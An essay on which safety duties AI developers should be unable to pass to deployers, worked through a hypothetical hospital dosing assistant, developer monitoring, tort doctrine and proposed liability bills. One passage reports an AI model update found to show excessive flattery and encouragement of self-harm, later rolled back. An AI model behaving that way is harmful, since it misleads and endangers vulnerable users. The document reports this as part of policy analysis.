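# Which safety duties AI developers should not be able to pass on to deployers and users

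## The AI supply chain and the ways responsibility can be passed along it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what AI can do. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, have the money and computing power to train one. Some people use these models directly, through the developer's own chatbot. Many others use them at work, in a product that another firm built and their employer bought, with the developer several contracts away. To make a model safe, developers test it for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse some requests and to act as people intend (the aim that researchers call alignment), and monitor for misuse. The question is which of these tasks a developer should remain responsible for even when another firm has agreed to take them over. Such obligations have long been known in law as non-delegable duties, which a party may hire someone else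 to perform while remaining liable if the job goes wrong.

The question matters partly because AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. The rest falls on other firms, governments, or whoever gets hurt.

### A model, a hospital and a patient

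In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, collected over 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. They describe the supply chain as more a network than a line, because many firms play several roles and some links run in circles. Treating it as a line is still good enough for analysing one injury to one person.

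Suppose a developer trains a general model. A software firm fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller dataset of clinical notes and dosing tables, and sells the resulting drug-dosing assistant to hospitals. One hospital puts it on its wards, where a nurse enters a patient's weight and test results and asks for a dose. The assistant returns a figure several times too high, the nurse gives that dose, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The patient has no contract with the developer and has probably never heard of the software firm.

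The bad figure could have several causes, and more than one may apply. The developer may have known from its tests that the model gives wrong numbers in a confident tone. The fine-tuning may have weakened the model's tendency to warn about unusual doses. The hospital may have stopped requiring a second person to check, or the nurse may have mistyped the weight.

A deployer is any firm or public body that uses a model in its own product, service or work, so both the software firm and the hospital are deployers. The nurse is the user. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call someone in the patient's position the recipient, meaning a person who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. They also describe how knowledge is spread along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use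 the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about a flaw that someone found further up the chain. A warning can fail to reach the ward because a firm kept it confidential, because nobody noticed the risk, or because the risk appears only when one firm's component interacts with another's.

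Reed and colleagues conclude that a rule placing the whole burden on one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a good argument against making the developer or the hospital solely liable, but a much weaker one against a rule under which the developer keeps certain duties and the others keep theirs.

### What the developer can see and change

How much the developer could have done about the wrong dose depends on how the software firm got hold of the model.

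With plain API access, the model stays on the developer's computers and the software firm's product sends it requests over the internet. Here the firm writes standing instructions for the model and builds its product around them, without retraining the model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, rates the developer's control as high because the developer can impose both technical and legal limits on use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can also monitor traffic, slow it down, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe one such withdrawal in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm,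 and the company went back to an earlier version.

How much the developer can see depends partly on its data terms. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) posted in January, however, a customer such as a hospital could process US patient data only with settings that kept its content out of those logs, so the nurse's question would have left no readable trace there. OpenAI has since added options that let automated systems check such traffic, including one that stores it in encrypted form and bars human review unless the law requires it. Anthropic took a stricter line for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* page sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

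Intermediaries further limit what the developer can see. If a hospital's supplier uses a model through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon holds any retained prompts and answers and does not share them with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The developer may also be unable to tell one nurse from another. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide, for example, recommends that deployers send a coded identifier for each end user but does not require it. Monitoring is also aimed mainly at misuse, so an honest question that gets an incorrect number in reply would probably not trigger it, and the developer would learn of the error only if someone on the ward noticed and reported it.

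In a second arrangement, the software firm retrains the model on the developer's own service. Under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the firm uploads at least ten example prompts with the answers it wants, and OpenAI's system adjusts the model to match. OpenAI then tests the result in 13 categories of harm, among them hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. On its equivalent service, Microsoft also screens the training data and rejects the job if it finds seriously harmful content. So the developer, or the host, handles both the training data and the retrained model, and could in principle test for anything. But none of OpenAI's 13 categories measures whether a drug dose is correct, and the company tells customers to run their own evaluations for their own use.

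This middle arrangement is shrinking. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date when even active customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A firm that wants to retrain a model will have to find another host or use open weights, over which the developer has the least control.

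With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and the software firm downloads, runs and alters its own copy. The developer cannot monitor that copy, patch it or call it back. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update, but it could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had over 3 million downloads a month. Anyone can switch off the filters that come with an open model. Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally erode them. If the developer publishes a corrected version, it reaches the hospital only if the software firm chooses to install it. Open weights also have advantages for the hospital, because patient data can stay on the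 premises and outside researchers can examine the model for faults that its maker missed or did not mention.

Developers lose control of a model when they release its weights freely, and this supports two different conclusions about their duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reads the European Union's AI Act as relaxing some of the developer's obligations for such models, because it is impractical to hold a developer to duties it can no longer carry out. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, infer that a developer should apply more cautious limits before it releases an open model, since it cannot rely on corrections afterwards. The two conclusions are compatible because the first concerns duties after release and the second concerns duties before it. The developer of an open model cannot monitor how it is used after release,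 but it did choose the training data, decide whether to run tests, and decide to publish.

### What the patient can claim, and from whom

*Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study of an AI translation tool for hospitals, quotes one lawyer as saying, "If something goes wrong, a patient's going to sue everybody." The patient in the dosing case would have two main kinds of claim.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. The patient has to show that someone who owed a duty of care fell short of it and that the failure caused the injury. A claim against the nurse is a familiar kind of case, and the hospital, as employer, will usually have to pay for the nurse's negligence (vicarious liability). A claim against the developer is harder to prove because the evidence about what reasonable testing would have found is in the developer's files.

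Under strict product liability, as *Explainability matters* (2025) explains in a healthcare setting, a manufacturer pays for the damage a defective product causes, however careful it was. The reasoning is that whoever profits from selling a product should also bear the losses from it. The patient must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability to makers of defective software and components. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes product liability as difficult to apply to the provider of a defective model.

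When several parties are liable, the amount the patient can collect from each depends on whether liability is joint and several or proportionate. Suppose the loss is $1 million and a court puts the software firm's share of the fault at 50 per cent, the hospital's at 30 and the developer's at 20. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the full $1 million from any one of them, and the three sort out the shares among themselves. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. If the software firm is bankrupt and can pay nothing, the patient still gets $1 million under joint and several liability, because the hospital and the developer must cover the firm's share, but only $500,000 under proportionate liability.

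Those percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) examines a similar chain, with separate companies supplying the data, the base model, the fine-tuning and the deployment, and identifies proving each company's causal contribution as a gap in existing doctrine. This difficulty falls mostly on the defendants under joint and several liability, but proportionate liability also places it on the patient, because every share a court assigns to an absent or insolvent firm reduces the award.

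### Four ways of passing it on

People who speak of a developer "passing on responsibility" may have any of four things in mind, and the patient's position differs in each.

A developer can hand safety work to deployers, but doing so does not by itself relieve the developer of responsibility for it. OpenAI asks deployers to attack their own applications to find weaknesses, to have a person review outputs in high-stakes settings and to know who their users are. This often makes sense, since a hospital can check doses against its own protocols and a developer cannot. For a translation tool used in a hospital, *Drawing Out Legal Risks* finds that the hospital has the most power to reduce the legal risks, because it sets the approved uses, the staff training and the procedure for reporting errors, and as a buyer it can press the developer for changes. A single hospital presumably has less influence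 over a frontier developer two contracts away.

Handing over the legal duty goes further than handing over the work, because the software firm or hospital then owes the duty instead of the developer, and the patient can no longer bring a claim against the developer for breaching it. A contract between two firms cannot ordinarily do this to a patient who never signed it, but legislation can, and so can a court that treats a later change as the real cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would reduce the developer's liability where someone downstream removes the safety guardrails, and increase that of the deployer or user. *Law at the Speed of AI* says, however, that recording a downstream firm as the system's owner does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. If a duty is non-delegable, the developer can still hand over the work but not the legal duty.

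An indemnity clause moves only the cost of a claim. The software firm promises to cover whatever the developer has to pay, but the patient can still sue the developer and collect. The developer then seeks reimbursement from the firm. If the firm has no money, the loss stays with the developer. If it can pay, the developer has less reason to spend on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, drawing on the economic analysis of accident law, makes the general point that a party that does not bear a loss tends to spend too little on avoiding it.

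Contribution also comes after payment, but it doesn't require a promise to reimburse. A party that has paid the patient asks a court to make the other liable parties reimburse their shares. In the $1 million case, a hospital that had paid everything could claim $500,000 from the software firm and $200,000 from the developer. Contribution shifts part of the bill based on a court's view of who was responsible, while an indemnity clause may shift all of it, depending on the bargaining power of the firms that signed it.

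### Duties to the state and duties to the patient

Developers and deployers also owe duties to the state. If the dosing assistant counts as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the hospital has to train its staff, arrange human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The software firm, as provider of the finished system, has to manage the system's risks and take it through a conformity assessment. The developer has to document the model and give the software firm the information it needs to comply. Teichmann attributes this division largely to control, with each party responsible for the stage it controls.

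A regulator enforces such duties and can act before anyone gets hurt, but any fine goes to public funds rather than to the patient. The civil duty is owed to the patient, who enforces it by suing, normally after the injury, and receives the damages. One lapse can breach both duties, but complying with the regulatory duty does not guarantee that the civil duty has been met. *Explainability matters* points out that a product with a safety certificate can still be defective, and that its maker then still owes compensation.

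The law can also move regulatory duties along the chain without an agreement between firms. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations, but it may not be able to meet them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says downstream firms depend on upstream assurances about how a model behaves, and warns that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lacked practical control.

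### Four positions

There are four positions on where the developer's duties should end. The first is that certain core safety duties should stay with the developer regardless of its contracts, so that an injured patient can always hold it liable for breaching them. The second is that responsibility should be divided among the developer, deployers and user according to what each controlled and where each was at fault. The third is that whoever deploys or misuses a model should answer for the harm, because they chose the use that caused it. The fourth is that contracts between firms and ordinary negligence law already allocate these duties well enough, so developers need no special rule.

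## What a non-delegable duty is and on whom it falls

A business that hires an independent contractor does not usually have to pay for the contractor's negligence. Unlike employees, independent contractors run their own businesses and decide how to do the job. If a bakery pays a courier company to deliver bread and the courier's driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist claims against the courier company, not the bakery. Judge Salmon (2019), in *Cory Allen Jones v. Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission*, repeats the usual justification that the hirer has no right to control how the contractor works, so the job counts as the contractor's own enterprise, and the contractor is the right party to prevent the risk and spread its cost. Non-delegable duties are exceptions to this rule.

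### The American exceptions

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that is not itself law but that courts often follow, states the rule in section 409 and lists about twenty exceptions in sections 410 to 429. Maryland's highest court once said that the exceptions had practically subsumed the rule. Under sections 410 to 415, the hirer is liable for its own fault, such as choosing an incompetent contractor or giving bad instructions. Under sections 416 to 429, the hirer is liable even if it did nothing wrong, because the work is inherently dangerous or because of the hirer's relationship to the public or the injured person. Courts commonly explain these later sections by saying that the hirer has a duty it is not free to delegate.

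The Maryland case shows that such a duty can cover a subcontractor's work. Cory Jones was driving through Montgomery County in 2013 when his car hit a manhole. Two workers had just lifted the cover and failed to put it back properly. They worked for a firm that photographed sewers, hired by a repair company under contract to the public sewer authority. The authority argued that it had no control over the subcontractor, but the court held that a jury could still find the authority liable. Anyone who commissions work on manholes in a public road can foresee the danger to drivers, and the judges saw no reason why a duty that continues after a contractor is hired should end when the contractor hires someone else.

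However, the hirer is not liable for "collateral" negligence by a contractor's staff, meaning carelessness outside the expected work. If an owner hires painters to paint windows in place, and they decide to take one out and accidentally drop it five floors, the owner is not liable.

The opinion is not precedent under Maryland's rules, but its reasoning is a good answer to a developer that argues it is too far removed from the ward to be liable. A party with a non-delegable duty cannot defend itself by pointing to the number of contracts between it and the harm. It is harder to show that the developer has such a duty, because the sewer authority had commissioned the work, whereas a developer does not commission a hospital to treat patients.

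Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the injured person must prove that the defendant hired a third party to do a job covered by the duty, that the third party did something wrongful, and that this was a substantial factor in causing harm. The duty can come from a statute, a regulation, a contract or earlier case law. For example, a car owner whose brakes fail must show both that they took care themselves and that no mechanic hired to inspect or repair the brakes was negligent.

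Liability for breaching a non-delegable duty still requires that somebody was careless, and the notes to the instruction quote the California Supreme Court distinguishing it from strict liability on this ground. The notes also quote an appeal court's explanation that non-delegable duties help ensure that the injured person has a defendant who can afford to pay.

### The swimming lesson

On 5 July 2000, a class from Whitmore Junior School in Essex had a swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon, during school hours and as part of the curriculum. The council responsible for the school had contracted the teaching out to Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services and supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. A ten-year-old girl got into difficulty in the water and survived with a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen.

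The girl sued the council, alleging among other things that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Neither was a council employee, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. Her lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. A High Court judge struck out that argument before trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision by two votes to one. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the argument in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, in which Lord Sumption (2013) gave the main judgment.

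The court had to decide whether the council had taken on a duty only to take care in what its own employees did, or a duty to see that whoever gave the lessons took care. On the limited facts then before the court, Sumption held that the council had the wider duty. It was free to hire out the work, but if the swimming teacher was careless, the council itself had broken its duty to the girl. He quoted Lord Blackburn, who said in 1881 that someone with such a duty may bargain with the contractor for an indemnity but cannot use the bargain to escape liability to the people injured.

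Sumption worried about the exception "eating up the rule". He put to one side the older English cases on hazards and dangerous work, many of which he thought rested on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary dangers. The degree of risk could not by itself make a duty non-delegable, he reasoned, because ordinary negligence law already adjusts the care required to the risk. An argument that frontier models are unusually dangerous would therefore not be enough on its own. In paragraph 23 he identified five features that the remaining cases share:

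1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, as prisoners and care-home residents probably are.
2. The claimant and the defendant already had a relationship, apart from the negligent act, that placed the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care. From that relationship a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant, beyond the usual duty to avoid causing injury.
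3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty, whether personally, through employees or through other people.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the third party is exercising the defendant's care of the claimant, with the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect.

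The relevant control is over the claimant. Sumption thought the council's lack of control over the pool was irrelevant, because the council had authority over the girl and had passed some of it to the swimming teacher.

He also distinguished providing a service from arranging one. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital it had engaged to treat soldiers' families, because it had only arranged the treatment. An education authority that had to arrange and pay for a child's transport was not liable for the taxi firm's negligence. A hospital that sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory was not liable for the laboratory's mistake, because the hospital was not treating the patient.

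Lady Hale, who agreed with Sumption, imagined three girls injured in identical swimming lessons. Amelia attends a fee-paying school, which must by contract see that care is taken. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state-funded school uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she alone could not sue her school. Hale reasonably thought this difference would perplex an ordinary person.

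Hale also answered a 1956 objection by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who thought that liability should rest on whoever was at fault, that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional insolvent contractor did not justify complicated rules. She replied that large organisations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. A small software firm that builds on a frontier developer's model might fit this description. But the developer's size alone does not put it in the position of Clara's school, which had undertaken to teach her.

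### Whose wrong it is

A defendant that breaches a non-delegable duty is liable for breaking its own duty, which comes from its relationship with the injured person. This is why, on Hale's account, a patient hurt by a careless nurse can recover from the hospital whether the nurse is on its payroll or comes from an agency. An employer that is vicariously liable for an employee, by contrast, pays because of its relationship with the wrongdoer, even though it has done nothing wrong itself.

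The *Restatement*'s introductory note instead describes this liability, covered in sections 416 to 429, as vicarious and closely analogous to an employer's liability for staff. The classification makes no difference to most injured people, but it can matter when no individual committed a wrong for which someone else could be vicariously liable, which is a real possibility when software does the work.

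Jonathan Morgan (2015), in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, argued that the concept of a non-delegable duty makes an already difficult area harder. He rejected easy parallels with contract law and did not think the idea of an "assumption of responsibility" helped either. Sumption had relied on both when he compared the council to someone who contracts to do work carefully and is then answerable for whoever does it, and asked whether the council had assumed responsibility for the care that others took.

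This is somewhat artificial. The council had promised the girl nothing about contractors, and the judges imputed the responsibility to it because they thought its position justified doing so. Morgan saw a case for openly recognizing vicarious liability for independent contractors, now that businesses and public bodies outsource so many of their functions, and he wanted courts to address that question directly. On his approach, courts should not begin by looking for a responsibility that a developer has "assumed" towards a patient. Someone would still have to show that the developer had outsourced one of its own functions.

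### Applying the five features to a developer

The patient in the dosing case was vulnerable and had no influence over how the developer trained or tested the underlying model. In these respects, the patient resembles the girl at the pool.

The developer has no prior relationship of care with the patient. It did not admit the patient, has no authority over anyone on the ward and does not know that the patient exists, so a court would have difficulty inferring that it had promised to protect the patient. The patient does depend on the model being sound, but people also depend on syringes and lifts being sound, and the makers of those products do not have the people who rely on them in their custody.

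The developer also delegated none of its own work to the hospital. A school that hires a swimming teacher hands over part of its own job, but treating the patient was never the developer's job. The hospital pays the software firm, which pays the developer, so a Californian plaintiff would struggle to prove that the developer "hired" either of them. If the hospital had dropped its second check on doses, it was negligent in its own work, not in a function that the developer had entrusted to it.

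A developer's own chatbot comes closer, because a troubled fourteen-year-old who talks to it every night is vulnerable and already has a relationship with the company that runs it. But an account does not give the company anything like a teacher's authority over the child. Even if a court did find a relationship of care, it might not need this doctrine, because the company would typically be running the service itself and would be liable for its own negligence in the ordinary way.

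A developer is also a hirer in the usual sense, and does delegate work, when it pays an outside laboratory to test whether its model gives usable instructions for making a poison. If the laboratory tests carelessly, the doctrine keeps the developer responsible only if the developer already owed the public a duty to carry out such tests. The contract with the laboratory does not create that duty.

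A statute could create a non-delegable duty. Sumption accepted that when a statute puts a positive duty on a defendant personally, the defendant remains legally responsible for the work even after entrusting it to someone else. In an example from the Maryland opinion, a concrete porch slab collapsed because the firm that made it had laid the reinforcing rods in the wrong direction, in breach of the city's building code. Both the owner of the house and the general contractor were liable, although neither had made the slab, because the code was a safety measure and the duty to comply with it was non-delegable. By the same reasoning, a developer with a statutory duty to test for dangerous abilities could not avoid liability to an injured person by blaming its testing contractor, if the statute also gave that person a claim.

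### The trust that cannot blame the developer

English lawyers have already applied these ideas to AI and found that the deployer was bound. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which works to clarify how English law applies to new technologies, published a *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

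In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it in patient care. A defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect is the developer's fault. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has assumed responsibility for providing. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, connect the example to the features in paragraph 23 of *Woodland* and add that such duties are rare.

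The example was new in the final version. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the consultation draft had covered only vicarious liability. A hospital cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system as it can for a nurse, because the system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. A non-delegable duty avoids this problem because the breach is the hospital's own. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce considers that the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

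A trust that has compensated the patient may still recover money from the developer, either by seeking a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 or by relying on an indemnity, if it negotiated one. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises healthcare providers that robust indemnities in their purchase contracts will be crucial. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that the contract may instead limit what the trust can recover.

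The statement does not bind any court, and the example is less certain than its wording suggests. Sumption described a third party who exercises the defendant's care of the claimant, as the swimming teacher did. A company that sells diagnostic software does not look after patients. A judge might treat it as a supplier of equipment, or might decide that this difference should not matter because the software does work a radiologist used to do. The second view seems to fit the reasons for the duty better, since the patient depends on the hospital just as much whether a radiologist or software reads the scan.

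The duty is also limited to seeing that care is taken. Lord Blackburn denied in 1883 that a duty of this sort guarantees that no damage will occur. The trust could not escape liability for a negligent developer's mistake by showing that it had been careful itself. But if the developer, the trust and the clinicians had all taken reasonable care and the tool still gave a wrong answer, the patient could not recover compensation under the principle in *Woodland* alone.

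The developer may also owe the patient a duty, even though the trust is liable. The Taskforce thinks that developers may sometimes owe an ordinary duty of care, which requires them to be careful themselves but does not make them answerable for what others do with the model.

### Makers who leave the finishing to others

American courts have held manufacturers liable in a different way, and the leading case involved a car. In October 1958 Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from a dealer in California. About six weeks later the car pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a post, seriously injuring him and his sister. An expert testified that the brakes had applied themselves because a piston had not retracted far enough. Possible causes included dirt, a wrong-sized part and bad adjustment, but the crash had damaged the car too badly for anyone to check.

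In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*, Justice Traynor (1964), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that Ford had made the "completed product" and so could not delegate to anyone else the duty to see that buyers received cars without dangerous defects. Ford had argued that the plaintiffs had to prove the car was defective when it left Ford's control. The car had passed through two other dealers before it reached the one that sold it, and that dealer had removed the power steering unit. The trial judge ended the case against Ford, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. Ford relied on its dealers to make the final inspections, corrections and adjustments before its cars were ready to drive away, but it could not escape liability by pointing to something a dealer had done or failed to do.

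This covered two claims, one in strict liability and one for the negligence of someone for whom Ford was responsible. On both, Traynor built on earlier decisions about component parts. Under those decisions, a manufacturer could not avoid strict liability by tracing a defect to another company's component, and it was liable for negligence by suppliers and subcontractors that made the finished product defective. In 1916, New York's highest court had held Buick responsible for a car whose wheels it had bought from a reputable manufacturer. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives a narrower ground for that decision, that Buick should have subjected the parts to ordinary and simple tests. Ford's liability went further than Buick's, because Ford was responsible for work that others did after the car had left its possession.

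Vandermark's sister was a passenger in her brother's car. She could sue Ford even though she had bought nothing from Ford or the dealer and was not in the custody of either. The most important difference from the swimming case is that Ford's duty arose from making a product and putting it on the market, and did not require a relationship of care.

The dealer was also strictly liable for the injuries. Its sales contract had limited its obligation to replacing faulty parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles, but the court held that this limit was immaterial to strict liability. Traynor thought it fair to hold both companies liable because they could adjust the cost between themselves in their continuing business.

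In 2022 a California appeal court divided on whether the rule makes a manufacturer liable for its dealers' negligence even when nobody alleges a manufacturing defect. Chad Defries was riding a Yamaha dirt bike when, on his account, the throttle assembly came off the handlebar. He blamed the dealer that had assembled the bike. The jury found for Yamaha's American distributor, but the appeal court ordered the trial court to set aside the judgment on the negligence claim because the trial judge should have told the jury that the distributor was liable for any negligent assembly by its dealer. According to Justia's summary of *Defries v. Yamaha Motor Corporation, U.S.A.*, the majority extended the rule about Ford to distributors and held that Yamaha's distributor would be jointly liable with the dealer.

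Legal Newsline's *Dissenting judge* reports that Judge Frank Menetrez called the decision a "sweeping new rule" that every lawyer and judge in California had failed to notice in *Vandermark* for 58 years. He also objected that the jury instruction on non-delegable duties concerns contractors a defendant hires, and Yamaha does not hire its dealers. The majority replied that William Prosser, the leading scholar of the subject in the 1960s, had regarded *Vandermark* as the most extreme decision of its kind.

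The majority's reasons concern the purpose of the rule, although the wording of the instruction supports Menetrez. A distributor that is liable for bad assembly has an incentive to supervise its dealers and to stop one dealer's mistake from recurring at another. The injured rider also does not have to find out whether the dealer ignored good instructions or the distributor gave bad ones. This second reason applies with some force to a patient who cannot tell whether the developer's training or the software firm's fine-tuning caused a wrong dose.

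### Which cases can support a duty on developers

The cases about manufacturers are the better foundation. They protect strangers, and they cover companies that sell an unfinished product and rely on others to make it safe. A developer that releases a model knowing that it confidently states wrong numbers, and leaves its customers to catch them, is somewhat like Ford. Without a statute to supplement it, the swimming case places the duty on the hospital.

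The main obstacle to applying *Vandermark* to the developer is the phrase "completed product". Ford made the whole car and its dealers adjusted it. In the dosing example, the software firm makes the assistant that hospitals buy, and the developer supplies a component, though a very large one. Read strictly, *Vandermark* prevents the software firm from blaming the developer but does not settle what the developer owes. The case fits the developer better when the deployer contributes less. It would be fairly natural to call the assistant the developer's completed product if a hospital gave its nurses the developer's own assistant with only a few settings changed, but strained if a firm had retrained the model on clinical data and built a dosing system around it.

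A court must also be willing to treat a model as a product, which is not in question for cars and dirt bikes. In Britain, Clyde & Co note that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to pure software. A scanner with built-in AI might qualify as a product, while a chatbot used by a clinician might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is due to review the definition.

How a developer releases its model also matters. Traynor assumed that maker and dealer had a continuing business relationship in which they could share the cost, and the judges in the Yamaha case assumed that a distributor could influence how its dealers worked. A developer that offers its model through an API can do both, at least with its direct customers, but it may be able to do neither with someone who downloads open weights. In that case, the remaining argument is that the developer should be responsible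 for the model's condition on the day of release.

Even read broadly, these cases cover only defects in what the maker puts on the market, including defects that arise in finishing work it leaves to others. They would let the patient sue the developer over such a defect, alongside the hospital, much as Vandermark could sue both Ford and the dealer, but they would not make the developer liable for a nurse who mistyped the patient's weight or a hospital that abandoned its second check. A legislature could provide a firmer basis by requiring the developer to test the model and giving people injured by a breach the right to sue. Sumption's reasoning would then apply to the developer too, whoever carried out the tests.

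## The view that developers' core safety duties should be impossible to contract away

Case law gives the patient in the dosing example only an uncertain claim against the developer, so people who want to stop developers from contracting away their duties have turned to legislation. The fullest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states that the non-profit published in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a federal bill with a similar aim, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

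The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products of every kind that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states implement it through their own national laws.

### The case for a fixed duty

The case starts from the design choices, training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms that only the developer has. The Institute's draft findings list these and conclude that the developer is best placed to prevent harm. In the dosing example, the developer may hold a test report showing that the model gives wrong numbers in a confident tone. The software firm cannot get that report from anyone else, and the hospital may not know it exists. A contract that made the hospital responsible for the fault would give the job of fixing it to a party that could neither see nor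 change it.

This argument is convincing for duties that depend on those materials, such as testing the model before release and warning customers about known faults. It does not cover everything that can go wrong on a ward. The hospital, not the developer, decides whether a second person checks each dose. So the argument supports barring developers from contracting away some core duties, and the drafters of any such law have to decide which.

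The Institute also claims that developers routinely use business contracts to shift liability onto firms with "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" harm from the underlying model. Its findings include no figures on how common such contracts are, though "limited" is a fair description of what these firms can do. The software firm can and should test its assistant with thousands of dosing questions, but it cannot search the training data for a corrupted dosing table or read what the developer's own testers found. If the developer updates the model, the firm's results may no longer hold.

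Another argument is that the patient never consented to the contract that the two firms negotiated, or at least signed. Telling people to check the answers themselves passes the duty on in a similar way, without even a contract. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check them and know not to trust AI blindly. Google supplied those summaries directly to the public, so the ruling does not settle what a developer owes when another firm deploys its AI.

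The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a companion bill on strict liability, also argues that a single failure of a very powerful model, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause losses that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. A small firm's promise to cover the developer's liability would then be worth almost nothing, although a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the developer as well.

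These arguments do not all support the same rule. The patient's lack of consent is a reason not to let a contract defeat the patient's claim, but it has no bearing on how two consenting firms later divide the cost. A ban on cost-shifting between firms needs another justification. Its supporters argue that small deployers have to accept whatever terms a frontier developer offers, and that a developer that never bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin argued that letting victims sue will force AI companies to design for safety. An indemnity from deployers would reduce that pressure on developers.

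### Making the developer the manufacturer

The model bill would settle two points that *Vandermark* leaves open. Section 4 makes a frontier model a product, even when the developer delivers it as an online service. Section 5 makes the developer its manufacturer. The patient would not have to persuade a judge that the dosing assistant was the developer's completed product, because the model inside it would itself count as a product. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else's substantial alteration of the model had caused the harm.

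The bill applies more broadly than its title suggests, and would probably cover many models well behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is anyone who has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations (a figure each state could change), or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if nobody meaningfully controlled it.

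Even so, the patient could not win merely by showing that the dose was wrong. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective under the state's ordinary product liability law and that the defect caused the injury. Section 7 lists what a court should weigh, including:

- whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped what the model was doing;
- whether the firms in the chain had reasonable protections against theft of the weights, misuse and the removal of safeguards;
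- whether the developer tested the model properly before release;
- whether the developer and others gave adequate warnings to the firms and users further down.

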